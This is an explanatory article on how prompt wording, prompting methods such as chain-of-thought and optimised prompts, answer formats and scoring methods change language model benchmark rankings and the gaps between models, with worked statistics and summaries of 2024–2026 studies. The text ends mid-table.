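# How prompting affects the ranking of language models and the gaps between them

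## What would it mean for a prompt to change which model is strongest?

A large language model is a program that produces text in response to other text, called a prompt. Researchers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for marking the answers. They usually score each model by its accuracy, the proportion of questions it gets right, and rank the models by that score. But an evaluator can present the same question in many ways, such as by adding instructions, showing solved examples or asking for written reasoning, and these choices often change the score. A score therefore depends on both the model and the prompt, though a ranking usually lists only the models.

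A change of prompt that raises every model's score by the same amount leaves their order and the gaps between them unchanged. If the new prompt helps some models more than others, the gaps change, and a weaker model may overtake a stronger one.

Even with the prompt fixed, accuracy can mean two things. In *New Report* (2026), NIST, the US standards institute, separates benchmark accuracy, which covers only the questions in the set, from generalized accuracy, which covers all the similar questions that someone might have asked. A model that answers 140 of 200 questions correctly has a benchmark accuracy of exactly 70%, but its generalized accuracy can only be estimated, with a margin of error. Two models can therefore differ clearly in benchmark accuracy while it remains unclear whether they differ in generalized accuracy. People who ask which model is strongest normally want to know about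 generalized accuracy.

### One question, several prompts

A prompting method is a general way of putting a task to a model. The main methods are easiest to see when applied to a single question, such as this one, slightly reworded from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022): a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more, so how many does it have now?

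| Method | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot | The apple question, then "Give only the final number." |
| Few-shot | "Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. How many now? 11." Then the apple question. |
| Few-shot chain-of-thought (CoT) | "Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. How many now? The cans hold 2 × 3 = 6, and 5 + 6 = 11. The answer is 11." Then the apple question. |
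| Zero-shot CoT | The apple question, then "Work through the steps before you give the final number." |

Few-shot prompts normally contain several such examples; Wei and colleagues wrote eight for most of their arithmetic tests. In their illustration, the model gives a wrong answer, 27, after an example without working. After an example with working, it writes 23 − 20 = 3 and then 3 + 6 = 9. A language model writes its output a piece at a time, and each piece depends on everything before it, so once it has written the 3, it only has to add 6.

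This scheme is less clear-cut for reasoning models. Developers train these models to reason at length before answering, whether or not the prompt asks for it, so a zero-shot prompt and a zero-shot CoT prompt may have nearly the same effect. Evaluators can often adjust the amount of reasoning through a separate reasoning effort setting.

Rewording a prompt is a smaller change than switching method. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) counts prompts as variants of one another only if they share the same task, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. "Solve this problem" and "Find the answer to this problem" are variants by this definition. A direct prompt and a CoT prompt are not, and Messing recommends treating the switch between them as a separate factor in the design because it may change what the benchmark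 measures.

The most elaborate forms of prompting overlap with engineering. A prompt optimiser is a program that searches for the instructions and examples that produce the best scores on practice questions. A scaffold, or harness, is the program around a model that gives it tools and memory and lets it take actions in a loop.

### What can move a gap

Suppose every model in a comparison answers the benchmark under every prompt. Each score then splits into five parts:

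score = overall mean + model effect + prompt effect + interaction + noise

The overall mean is the average of the whole table. The model effect is how far a model's average over all the prompts lies above or below that mean, and the prompt effect is how far a prompt's average over all the models does. The interaction is the difference between the average score of a particular model and prompt over repeated runs and the score those three parts predict. Noise is the difference between a single run's score and that average. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) uses this formula for medical agents, with harnesses in place of prompts. Messing adds terms for the individual questions and for temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is.

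Now subtract one model's score from another's under the same prompt. The overall mean is in both scores and cancels. So does the prompt effect, because both models received the same prompt. What remains is

gap = difference in model effects + difference in interactions + difference in noise

The model effects are averages over all the prompts, so they don't change when the evaluator switches prompts. Only the interaction and the noise can change the gap between models. A prompt that raised every score by 30 points would have a large prompt effect but wouldn't change the ranking.

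In an invented example of the interaction, model A scores 70% under a direct prompt and model B scores 50%, a gap of 20 points. The evaluator then switches to CoT. The two models gain an average of 15 points in each row below, and the rows differ only in how the gain is split between them.

| Outcome | A with CoT | B with CoT | Gap (A minus B) | Interaction for A with CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shift | 85 | 65 | 20 | 0 |
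| Widening | 90 | 60 | 30 | +2.5 |
| Narrowing | 80 | 70 | 10 | −2.5 |
| Reversal | 72 | 78 | −6 | −6.5 |

In the widening row, the four scores (70, 50, 90 and 60) have a mean of 67.5. A's average is 80, so its model effect is 12.5, and the CoT average is 75, so the prompt effect is 7.5. The mean and the two effects add up to 87.5, but A scored 90 with CoT, so the interaction is 2.5. The other three cells have interactions of the same size, two of them negative, and together the four interactions widen the gap by 10 points.

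B overtakes A when B's gain exceeds A's gain by more than the original gap. In the reversal row, B gains 28 points and A gains 2, a difference of 26 points, which is more than the original gap of 20. If A had started only one point ahead, a difference of two points would have been enough. A still has the higher average in the reversal row, 71 against 64, so a leaderboard that averaged over the two prompts would put A first, although a user who always prompts with CoT would do better with B.

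This is why figures for the share of score variation due to prompts or harnesses need careful interpretation. Wang and colleagues define a "harness share" that adds the harness effect and the interaction together, which is a sensible measure of how much the harness matters to a score. But only the interaction can change a ranking, and even a large interaction may only widen the gaps between models without changing their order. They also prove that whether scores vary more across harnesses or across models depends only on the two main effects, because the interaction adds equally to both. So we can't tell whether rankings reverse from a finding that prompts matter more than models on that measure.

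Distinguishing an interaction between a model and a prompt from noise requires running each pairing more than once, because a single run mixes the two together. A longer benchmark averages out the luck of which questions it contains, but not this interaction, which in Messing's variance formula shrinks with the number of prompts, not the number of questions.

*SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) also counts ties separately. For each pair of models, it counts the configurations (prompts and other settings) under which A is strictly ahead, those under which B is strictly ahead, and those under which they tie. It then takes the smaller of the two strict counts as a share of all configurations. If A leads under 7 of 10 prompts, B leads under 2, and they tie under 1, the share is 0.2. If A leads under 7 and they tie under 3, the share is zero. Any share above zero means that each model leads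 under at least one configuration. The share doesn't measure the size of a reversal, because a lead of a tenth of a point counts as much as a lead of ten points. An evaluator who tries more prompts also has more chances of finding a reversal.

### Widening depends on the scale

Suppose CoT takes a weak model from 50% to 60% and a strong one from 90% to 95%. Has the gap widened?

| Measure of the difference | Before | After | Change |
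|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 40 | 35 | Narrows |
| Ratio of error rates | 50 / 10 = 5 | 40 / 5 = 8 | Widens |
| Log-odds | 2.20 | 2.54 | Widens |

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. A model at 90% accuracy has nine right answers for each wrong one, which gives log-odds of 2.20, while 50% accuracy gives zero. The scale stretches the regions near 0% and 100%, where a model has few points left to lose or gain.

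All three measures are valid. Percentage points suit someone who will hand over a thousand tasks and wants to know how many more the better model will complete. Someone who bears the consequences of every mistake will care that the weaker model now makes eight times as many as the stronger one, up from five times as many. Most benchmark tables use percentage points, so that is the scale to assume when none is stated.

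Psychologists have run into the same difficulty. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, considered a memory experiment in which correct answers fall off faster in one condition than in another. The rate of correct answers is only an indirect sign of what the experimenter wants to measure, the quality of the stored information. Loftus drew four curves that might connect the two, all of them rising throughout. The interaction survived under two of the curves, vanished under another and reversed under the last. Accuracy is an indirect sign of a model's capability in much the same way, and the curve connecting them is unknown. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, give an everyday example. On a 100 km journey, driving 10 km/h faster saves 30 minutes if the original speed was 40 km/h, but only about 14 minutes if it was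 60 km/h.

An order-preserving rescaling, which always keeps the higher score higher, cannot remove a reversal. If model A beats model B under one prompt and B beats A under another, both results still hold after any such rescaling.

The gap also widens on every order-preserving scale if the new prompt raises the stronger model's score, say from 70 to 75, and lowers the weaker model's, say from 50 to 45, because the upper end of the gap rises and the lower end falls. Loftus counts this pattern, like the reversal, as a crossover, because the lines cross on a graph with the models on the horizontal axis and one line for each prompt. But when both models gain and keep their order, there is always a rescaling that removes the interaction.

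### How far two rankings agree

Kendall's tau summarizes the agreement between two rankings of several models in one number. It is the number of pairs of models that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for exactly opposite ones.

Seven models form 21 pairs. If only two neighbours in the ranking swap places, 20 pairs keep their order and 1 reverses, so tau is 19/21, or 0.905. If only the top and bottom models swap, 11 pairs reverse and tau drops to −0.05. When models tie, researchers use tau-b, a variant that adjusts the denominator.

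Tau can be high even when the top model changes, because a swap between the top two models lowers it exactly as much as a swap between the bottom two. It also doesn't measure the gaps between models, so it can't show whether they widen or narrow. Finally, tau depends on which models are in the table. If 13 much weaker models are added and their order never changes, the same single swap leaves tau at 0.989, because there are now 190 pairs.

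Spearman's rho is calculated from the number of places each model moves between two rankings. For *n* models, it equals 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the number of places a model has moved. The single swap among seven models gives a rho of 0.964 but a tau of 0.905, so values of the two coefficients are not directly comparable.

Kendall's W measures how well many rankings agree. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) treat each prompt as a judge that ranks the models, then add up the ranks each model receives. These sums are furthest apart when every prompt gives the same ranking, in which case W is 1. If the rankings are unrelated, the sums are close together and W is near 0.

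### Same prompt, best prompt, unequal effort

The calculations so far give both models the same prompt. This shows which model does better with that wording, but the wording may happen to favour one of them. In *Best Practice* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a prompt which works badly with a model reveals little about what the model could do with a suitable one. For evaluators who want to learn what models can do, the Network advises eliciting each model's best performance and marking all the answers by the same criteria. Elicitation is any effort to get a model to show what it can do, by prompts, tools or further training.

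The comparison is then between A under its best prompt and B under its own best prompt. Mizrahi and colleagues call a model's score under its best prompt its maximum performance, and present it alongside average performance over all the prompts. The two measures can rank models differently. A model that scores 99% and 50% under two prompts has a higher maximum than one that scores 80% and 70%, but a slightly lower average (74.5% against 75%). Averaging log-odds instead of percentages would put the first model ahead on both measures, but the ranking by maximum performance is the same on every order-preserving scale.

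Picking the best of many noisy scores tends to overstate what a model can do, and the overstatement grows as the evaluator tries more prompts. Evaluators can avoid this by searching for prompts on one set of questions and reporting results on another. The Network suggests, as a starting point, using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. The search should also be about equally thorough for each model, or the comparison will reflect differences in search effort.

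Effort is unequal when one model gets the CoT prompt, the optimised prompt or the scaffold and the other gets a plain question. The prompt effect then no longer cancels. In the equal-shift row of the invented example, CoT adds 15 points to both models, and B with CoT (65%) trails A without it (70%) by only 5 points. A method that added 25 points to both would put B with the method ahead of A without it, even with no interaction between model and prompt. This comparison is useful for someone choosing between a bigger model and a better prompt, but it doesn't show a reversal, because A would lead by 20 points again if it got the same prompt.

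## Do rankings survive when the same question is worded differently?

Most benchmarks of the early 2020s contained only one wording of each task, so readers had to trust that another wording would have ranked the models the same way. Mizrahi and colleagues checked this with up to 16 open models, which anyone can download and run. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, rephrase the instructions for 25 tasks and removed the faulty versions by hand. For 14 more tasks, they used wordings that other researchers had written.

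| Benchmark | Wordings per task | Kendall's W, lowest to highest task |
|---|---|---|
| LMENTRY, 10 simple language tasks | about 240 | 0.27 to 0.54 |
| BIG-bench Hard, 15 tasks | about 175 | 0.63 to 0.87 |
| BIG-bench Lite, 14 tasks | 7 to 12 | 0.32 to 0.91 |

With hundreds of wordings, Kendall's W is almost equal to the average Spearman's rho between the model rankings from pairs of wordings. On the least stable LMENTRY task, that average is only about 0.27. Some of the disagreement between rankings on LMENTRY and BIG-bench Hard is due to chance, because the models answered only 100 questions per wording.

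Some of the reversals were far too large to be due to chance. One LMENTRY task asks for a word that doesn't contain a given letter. When the prompt asked for a word that "excludes" the letter, Flan-T5-Large got 54% right and the bigger Flan-T5-XL got 19%. When "lacks" replaced "excludes", Flan-T5-Large fell to 12% and Flan-T5-XL rose to 81%, so a 35-point lead for the smaller model became a 69-point lead for the larger one.

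Model families also ranked differently on best-prompt and average-prompt scores. On LMENTRY, models built on Meta's LLaMA matched models built on Google's T5 when each model got its best wording, but they fell behind on average across all wordings because they did extremely badly on many of them. In the rhyming task, Falcon 7B and Vicuna 13B tied for first with a best score of 74% but averaged 17% and 15%.

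A model that finds rhymes 74% of the time with one wording can presumably still rhyme when the request is rephrased. If its score drops, either it misunderstood many of the instructions or it answered in a form that the marking program couldn't read. Mizrahi and colleagues marked the BIG-bench tasks by exact string matching, which they call "somewhat strict". On BIG-bench Hard, where the models had struggled, they added an example of the expected answer format to every prompt and dropped the smallest models. Agreement between wordings was much higher there than on LMENTRY. The tasks also differ, so the comparison isn't clean, but answer format may have been part of the problem.

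In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) ranked 11 open models on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They then changed the format in ways that shouldn't matter to anyone who knows the answers. Several changes moved models by as many as eight places, and one moved a model by ten. The table gives the share of model pairs that kept their original order, and Kendall's tau, calculated from that share. A random reshuffle would keep about half the pairs in order.

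| Change | Pairs in the same order | Tau |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer always in position A | 45% | −0.09 |
| Right answer always in position B | 53% | 0.05 |
| Right answer always in position D | 85% | 0.71 |
| Options shuffled (three subjects only) | 56% | 0.13 |
| A, B, C, D replaced by $, &, #, @ | 69% | 0.38 |
| Small changes to the wording | over 90% | over 0.8 |

Llama 2 7B had a strong tendency to choose A, so it rose from last place to first when every right answer was in position A. Its accuracy went from 42% to 66%, while Yi 34B, which had led the original ranking with 73%, fell to just below 66%. With every right answer in position D, Llama 2 7B scored 23%, slightly worse than guessing.

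Only the last row concerns wording. Alzahrani and colleagues removed the subject's name from the instruction and, in another test, ended the prompt with "Correct Answer:" instead of "Answer:". The rankings hardly changed. These edits are milder than the ones Mizrahi and colleagues tried, so the two papers don't contradict each other. Still, the large ranking changes on MMLU came from moving or relabelling the options and from changing the scoring method, not from rephrasing.

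### How a scorer can miss a correct answer

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) replied in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from how answers are marked. Two common marking methods can count a right answer as wrong.

Log-likelihood scoring never lets the model write an answer. For a multiple-choice question it works like this:

1. The evaluator gives the model the question, the lettered options and a cue such as "Answer:".
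2. The model calculates a probability for every piece of text that could come next.
3. The scoring program looks up the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D", ignores everything else, and records the likeliest letter as the model's choice.

The program compares the log-likelihoods of the answer letters, which are the logarithms of their probabilities, and records the highest. For example, with invented figures, a model about to write "The answer is B" might give "The" a probability of 0.90 as the first word, "A" 0.03 and "B" 0.02. The program records A and marks the question wrong, though the model would have written B, the correct answer. If the evaluator adds "Reply with one letter only", the model moves most of its probability from "The" to "B", and the program marks the question right even though the model's knowledge hasn't changed. Models that start with a bare letter whatever the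 prompt gain nothing from the instruction. Because the effect of the instruction depends on the model, adding it can change the ranking.

In cloze scoring, as Alzahrani and colleagues call it, the program shows the model one answer option at a time and compares the probabilities of the options' full texts, adjusted for length. This removes any bias towards a particular letter, but models tend to score poorly. A hybrid method shows all the options together, then compares the probabilities of their texts instead of their letters. Alzahrani and colleagues recommend the hybrid as a compromise but admit that it doesn't make rankings fully stable.

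With rigid answer matching, the model writes a response and a program searches it for a fixed pattern, such as "Answer:" followed by a letter, then compares the result with the answer key. If the model writes "The right choice is (B)", the program finds no match and marks the answer wrong, even if B is correct. A looser pattern can pick out the wrong letter. For example, a program that takes the first capital A, B, C or D will read "A good place to start is the second law" as answer A.

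### The same models under an LLM judge

Hua and colleagues compared these methods with an LLM judge, a language model that is given the question, the correct answer and the tested model's full reply, and classifies the reply as matching the correct answer or not. They tested four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Gemma 2 and Ministral) and three small proprietary ones (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). For each of six benchmarks, they used 12 templates that varied the instructions, the option labels and how the reply was requested. The texts in one benchmark, NarrativeQA, were too long for three of the open models, so they tested only the other four models on it.

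The biggest change came on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Under log-likelihood scoring, Gemma 2 scored from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the same scoring, changing the option labels from letters to numbers completely reversed the order of the four open models. With the judge, Gemma 2's standard deviation fell to half a percentage point, and the average rho between templates for the four models rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

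Careful rules for checking answers can keep rankings as stable as an LLM judge does. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Hua and colleagues also used a rule-based program that simplifies algebraic expressions and checks whether two of them are equivalent. The average rho was 0.96 with either method, so the instability came from bad rules.

Following a format is arguably a skill in itself, and a benchmark that uses answer matching might reasonably penalise models that fail to do it, at least when the prompt states the format clearly. If a company's software reads a single letter from the reply, a model that writes a paragraph is no use to it. This argument is much weaker for log-likelihood scoring, because someone using a chatbot reads what the model writes and never sees the probability it would have given to the letter "A".

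Hua and colleagues also asked people to mark a sample of 50 questions per benchmark, each answered by one model under all 12 templates. On ARC-Challenge, 86% of the questions got the same verdict under every template. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, only 52% did. Human markers understand answers like "The right choice is (B)", so faulty marking can't explain the other 48%, which Gemma 2 got right under some templates and wrong under others. Accuracy can still stay steady across templates, because the model may gain about as many correct answers as it loses.

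### Why adding stronger models raises the correlation

GPQA is also where the reply's argument about rankings looks weakest. Hua and colleagues used log-likelihood scoring only for the four open models, but their main figure for the judge covers all seven, so the fair comparison is between the first two columns below.

| Benchmark | Log-likelihood, four open models | Judge, same four | Judge, all seven |
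|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

On GPQA, using the judge raises the average rho from 0.15 to 0.50, which is a real improvement but still too low for the ranking to be stable. The further rise to 0.90 is almost entirely a mathematical effect of adding three models.

For four models, Spearman's rho is 1 − 6Σ*d*²/60, where *d* is again the number of places a model moves, so an average rho of 0.50 means an average Σ*d*² of about 5. Adding three stronger models that always take the top three places in the same order leaves Σ*d*² at 5 but raises the denominator from 60 to 336. Rho becomes 1 − 30/336, or 0.91, close to the 0.90 the paper reports. The coefficient nearly doubles even though the order of the four open models varies as much as before.

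By the same calculation, adding three stronger models that always ranked above the four open ones in the same order would have raised the log-likelihood rho from 0.15 to 0.85. If every change of wording shuffled the four weaker models completely at random, and likewise the three stronger ones, but never moved a model from one group to the other, the average rho over all seven would still be 0.75. Hua and colleagues report a rho of 0.81 for all seven on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and describe it as high. It might be, but a value like that is compatible with a good deal of disorder inside each group.

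Rank correlation, then, rises with the spread of the models' scores. It falls when models are nearly tied, even if prompts hardly affect their scores. On ARC-Challenge, Llama 3.1 averaged 82.6% and Ministral 83.5% under the judge, and each varied by about a point from template to template. With four models, rho drops to 0.8 when two neighbours in the ranking swap places. If only these two models swapped, and did so in about two in five pairs of templates, the average rho would be 0.92, which is what the paper reports. So a rho of 0.92 may reflect only that two models are less than a point apart. The rho of 0.50 on GPQA could also come from close scores, or it could come from large shifts between templates. A reader needs the gaps between models as well as rho to tell which.

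*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for German public administration, tested 15 models with three prompts for summarising 850 EU legal documents, which is not a reasoning task. The prompts differed in content as well as wording. One was generic, one described the setting, and one asked for four named sections. On a combined quality score from 0 to 1, the typical model's result varied by 0.034 across the prompts, about 14% of the 0.242 gap between the best and worst models.

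Some models moved by up to seven places between prompts, even though the typical variation in their scores was small. The fifteen models' scores spanned 0.242, so if they were evenly spaced, neighbouring models would be only 0.017 apart, half of the typical variation. Models in the middle of the table were even closer together. The average Kendall's tau between prompts was 0.68, which means that about 17 of the 105 pairs of models changed order from one prompt to another. The top and bottom groups stayed apart under all three prompts.

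Part of the 14% also can't affect the ranking. The average score across all the models rose by 0.021 from the generic prompt to the most specific one, and a rise that all models share doesn't change their order. Dalerci and colleagues found no sign that any prompt favoured a particular family of models. They recommend reading the ranking as broad tiers, which seems right for any table where the gap between neighbouring models is smaller than the gap between one model's scores under two reasonable prompts.

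There is little evidence on the newest models. *AlienBench* (2026), published in November, tests how far models' inventions depart from familiar forms, which again isn't reasoning. It compares the standard prompt with five rewordings. In most of the comparisons, rankings agreed more than chance would predict, but that is a low standard, and with only ten responses per rewording the results could be quite noisy. Mistral Large 4, released in October 2026, did worst under the standard prompt, averaging 5.16, compared with 5.27 to 7.97 under the five rewordings.

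### Rewording the question itself

In the studies so far, researchers mostly changed the instructions or the layout and left the questions alone. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) rewrote 500 problems from each of three benchmarks: GSM8K (school arithmetic), MMLU and MATH-Hard. They used one language model to produce about 20 versions of each problem, for instance by making it more polite, setting it in an artist's studio or breaking it into smaller questions, and another to discard versions whose answer had changed. Eight open models, none larger than 34 billion parameters, then answered the problems with step-by-step reasoning, and an LLM judge marked their answers.

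Whether a model solved a given problem often depended on the wording. Phi-4 got 93.4% of the original GSM8K problems right, but only 38.2% right under every version and 99.2% under at least one. The last two figures are more extreme than anything a user would see, because they take the worst or best version of each problem separately. Thakur and colleagues also didn't compare the automatic checks with human judgement, so some rewordings may have damaged the problem.

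The order of the models held up far better than the scores. The eight models form 28 pairs, and in the worst-case ranking no more than three of them reverse on any of the benchmarks. In the best-case ranking no more than two do. The gaps, however, changed a great deal, as two of the models show on GSM8K:

| GSM8K accuracy | GPT-OSS-20B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right under every version | 38.0% | 18.8% | 19.2 |
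| Right on the original | 94.8% | 82.6% | 12.2 |
| Right under at least one version | 99.0% | 97.4% | 1.6 |

The kinds of rewording that lowered accuracy most were largely the same across the paper's models, which helps to explain why the order survived. A rewording that lowers every model's score by a similar amount doesn't reorder them. The biggest swing that changed an order was on MATH-Hard, where Phi-4 led Granite 3.3 8B by 15 points on the original problems but trailed it by 2 when a problem counted as solved if the model answered any version correctly.

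Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, found rankings less steady. They made small changes to eight benchmarks, including typos, extra spaces, added personas, paraphrases, and stray characters such as quotation marks or newlines around the prompt. A single change altered the order of six open models from the Qwen 3 and Llama 3 families in 63% of cases. That figure includes even a swap between two neighbouring models, which leaves rho at 0.94.

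Some types of change altered the ranking much more than others. Padding with quotation marks or newlines gave the lowest correlations with the original ranking, 0.63 to 0.67 without solved examples in the prompt. Splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation gave 0.87 to 0.91. The table shows how many points some of the models lost under the most harmful paraphrase and the most harmful padding, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

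| Model | Worst paraphrase | Worst padding |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 5.7 | 0.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.9 | 6.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.5 | 5.4 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.6 | 16.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0 | 21.6 |

Paraphrasing, the closest of these changes to rewording the question, barely changed the scores of the open models. Quotation marks and newlines, which carry no meaning, lowered the scores of the two small open models by 16 to 22 points. The prompt asked these models to output only a letter, so part of that drop may come from replies in the wrong format.

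GPT-5 is the exception. It lost 5.7 points when questions were paraphrased, while Claude Opus 4.5 lost 0.4, so a rewording could move the gap between them by several points. Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with its reasoning at the lowest setting, and they warn that its results are a lower bound on its performance. They also suspect that GPT-4o, which wrote the paraphrases, may make questions easier by standardising the language. Human rewordings might lower scores more. They ran each test once, so they can't separate the effect of a prompt from the variation between runs.

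### Scoring faults in 2026 benchmarks

Faults in marking persisted after the exchange of 2024 and 2025. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) found many when they audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6 35B.

- One benchmark told models to stop writing at the first line break. Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so it stopped before it had given any answer. Removing the rule and allowing enough room for the reasoning raised its score by 85.9 points.
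- Another allowed replies of at most five tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. The service that ran GPT-5.4 rejected any limit below 16 and returned error messages, which the program then marked as answers. The score was 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens it was 81.4%.
- A third left unreadable answers out of the total. Gemma 4 gave two readable answers to 1,000 questions, both correct, and received 100%.

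All of these faults affected only some models, so they can reverse a ranking as well as lower a score. On RedSage-Bench, a set of 30,000 questions, the choice between the two scoring methods reversed the order of two models. Qwen3.6 led Gemma 4 by 40 points (85.9% to 45.7%) when a program extracted the answers from written replies, but trailed it by 27 points (59.2% to 86.6%) under log-likelihood scoring. Among the eight models whose scores depended on the method, the median change was only 2.8 points, though a few changed far more.

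Berriche and colleagues then reran everything with one consistent procedure, in which an LLM judge read the answers. All of the ten models except GPT-5.4 moved by at least three places on at least one benchmark. The rank correlation (rho) between the original and new rankings was −0.47 on a set of 100 security questions from MMLU, 0.03 on SecEval, and between 0.42 and 0.73 on the other six benchmarks. Resampling the questions left the direction of almost all the larger moves unchanged, so the choice of questions doesn't explain them.

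These correlations are lower than almost any that paraphrasing has produced in recent models. But the new procedure changed nine things together, including the prompt format, the length limit and the marking, so it's impossible to tell from the correlations how much of the change in ranking came from the prompts. *You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, puts the effect of prompt design at 5 to 9 points of accuracy on MMLU and three science and engineering benchmarks, while several of the cybersecurity faults changed scores by more than 80 points.

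### Rewording the judge's prompt

Using an LLM judge to fix bad marking makes the judge's own prompt part of the measurement. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) found that rankings can change when the judge's instructions are reworded. They did not reword the questions that the tested models answered, so the changes they found are changes in the marking.

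One study ranked four models (GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.6-Plus) under five versions of the judge's prompt, which human annotators had confirmed asked for the same evaluation. On one set of dialogues the ranking never changed, giving a rank correlation (tau) of 1.00. Tau was 0.80 on another set of dialogues and 0.64 on summaries. The ranking was least stable when the task was marking answers to SQuAD v2, a reading-comprehension test, for correctness. Tau averaged 0.18 on that task, and Qwen3.6-Plus ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the version of the prompt.

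This seems to conflict with the results of Hua and colleagues, who found that rankings under an LLM judge were very steady on questions with definite answers. When they replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash with GPT-4o mini as the judge, the average rho on ARC-Challenge only changed from 0.95 to 0.96. But their judge had the simpler job of deciding whether a reply matched the reference answer. The judge in the SQuAD test gave a mark from 1 to 5 for completeness and accuracy, and reasonable readers can differ over whether a correct but brief answer deserves a 4 or a 5. With only four models, and 100 answers per task in each of three samples, small shifts in these marks could easily swap models ranked next to each other. Subasic and colleagues don't report the gaps between the models, so it is hard to tell how serious the reversals were.

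Dalerci and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they had three models judge the same 200 answers on each measure. The judges agreed most on whether short answers to questions were factually correct, and clearly less on whether summaries were. On whether an answer was faithful to its source text, GPT-4o mini gave the lowest mark of the three on 90% of the samples, because it required explicit support in the text where Llama 3.3 accepted a reasonable inference. Rerunning the same judge changed the marks much less than switching judges. For reasoning benchmarks with a single correct answer, an LLM judge or a careful set of rules should therefore remove most of the instability that marking causes. For open-ended work, the doubt that Mizrahi and colleagues raised about testing models with one prompt also applies to a ranking from one judge with one prompt.

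## Do rankings survive a change of prompting method?

Switching to another prompting method can change how a model works on a question, so it can favour one model over another more than rewording the prompt can.

Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, measured this at Stanford with six models: o3 Mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 4B. Only o3 Mini ran as a reasoning model. The seven benchmarks had 5,351 test questions in all. Three were general: MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), GPQA and GSM8K. The other four were medical: MedCalc-Bench (calculations from patient notes), Medec (errors in clinical notes), and the exam questions of HeadQA and MedBullets. Every model answered every benchmark under five methods:

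- **HELM baseline:** the plain zero-shot prompt of HELM, Stanford's public evaluation suite.
- **Structured zero-shot:** the same instruction in the layout of DSPy, a toolkit that assembles prompts from separate parts.
- **Zero-shot CoT:** the DSPy layout with a request for step-by-step reasoning.
- **BFRS:** CoT plus solved examples that a prompt optimiser picks.
- **MIPROv2:** CoT plus examples and a new instruction, both from an optimiser.

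### How the two optimisers work

BFRS stands for "bootstrap few-shot with random search". It leaves the instruction alone and looks for good examples:

1. The model under test answers a set of practice questions.
2. The program throws away the wrong answers and keeps the right ones as candidate examples.
3. It draws a few candidates at random (three at most in this study), puts them in the prompt, and scores the model on a separate set of practice questions.
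4. It repeats the draw, 16 times here, and keeps the prompt with the highest score.

In the "bootstrap", the model supplies its own examples, so nobody has to write any. The program tries only a small fraction of the possible combinations. If a model gets 30 practice questions right, the program tries 16 of the 4,060 ways to choose three of them.

MIPROv2 collects examples in the same way but also searches for an instruction:

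1. A language model reads a summary of the dataset, some of the examples and the results of earlier trials, and proposes several instructions.
2. The program pairs an instruction with a set of examples and scores the pair on practice questions.
3. It updates a statistical estimate of which pairs are likely to score well, and uses the estimate to choose the next pair.
4. After 13 trials, it keeps the best pair.

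The two programs' searches differ mainly in step 3. MIPROv2 tries an instruction less often if it has scored badly with several sets of examples, whereas BFRS draws at random regardless of earlier scores.

Neither BFRS nor MIPROv2 was given the test questions. Each model got its own prompt, so models compared under either program had the same method and number of trials but differently worded prompts. The optimised prompts were about 1,700 to 1,800 tokens longer than HELM's, while the CoT prompt was 164 tokens longer.

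### The average order stayed the same

The table gives each model's accuracy in per cent, averaged over the seven benchmarks. The last column is the gap between the first and last models.

| Method | o3 Mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 4B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM baseline | 70.9 | 64.8 | 61.4 | 61.0 | 57.2 | 47.8 | 23.1 |
| Structured zero-shot | 73.2 | 65.1 | 61.7 | 59.7 | 59.2 | 49.3 | 23.9 |
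| Zero-shot CoT | 72.7 | 69.4 | 66.2 | 65.7 | 64.0 | 59.0 | 13.7 |
| BFRS | 73.1 | 69.3 | 66.2 | 65.9 | 64.2 | 60.3 | 12.8 |
| MIPROv2 | 73.1 | 69.8 | 66.2 | 65.3 | 62.1 | 60.4 | 12.7 |

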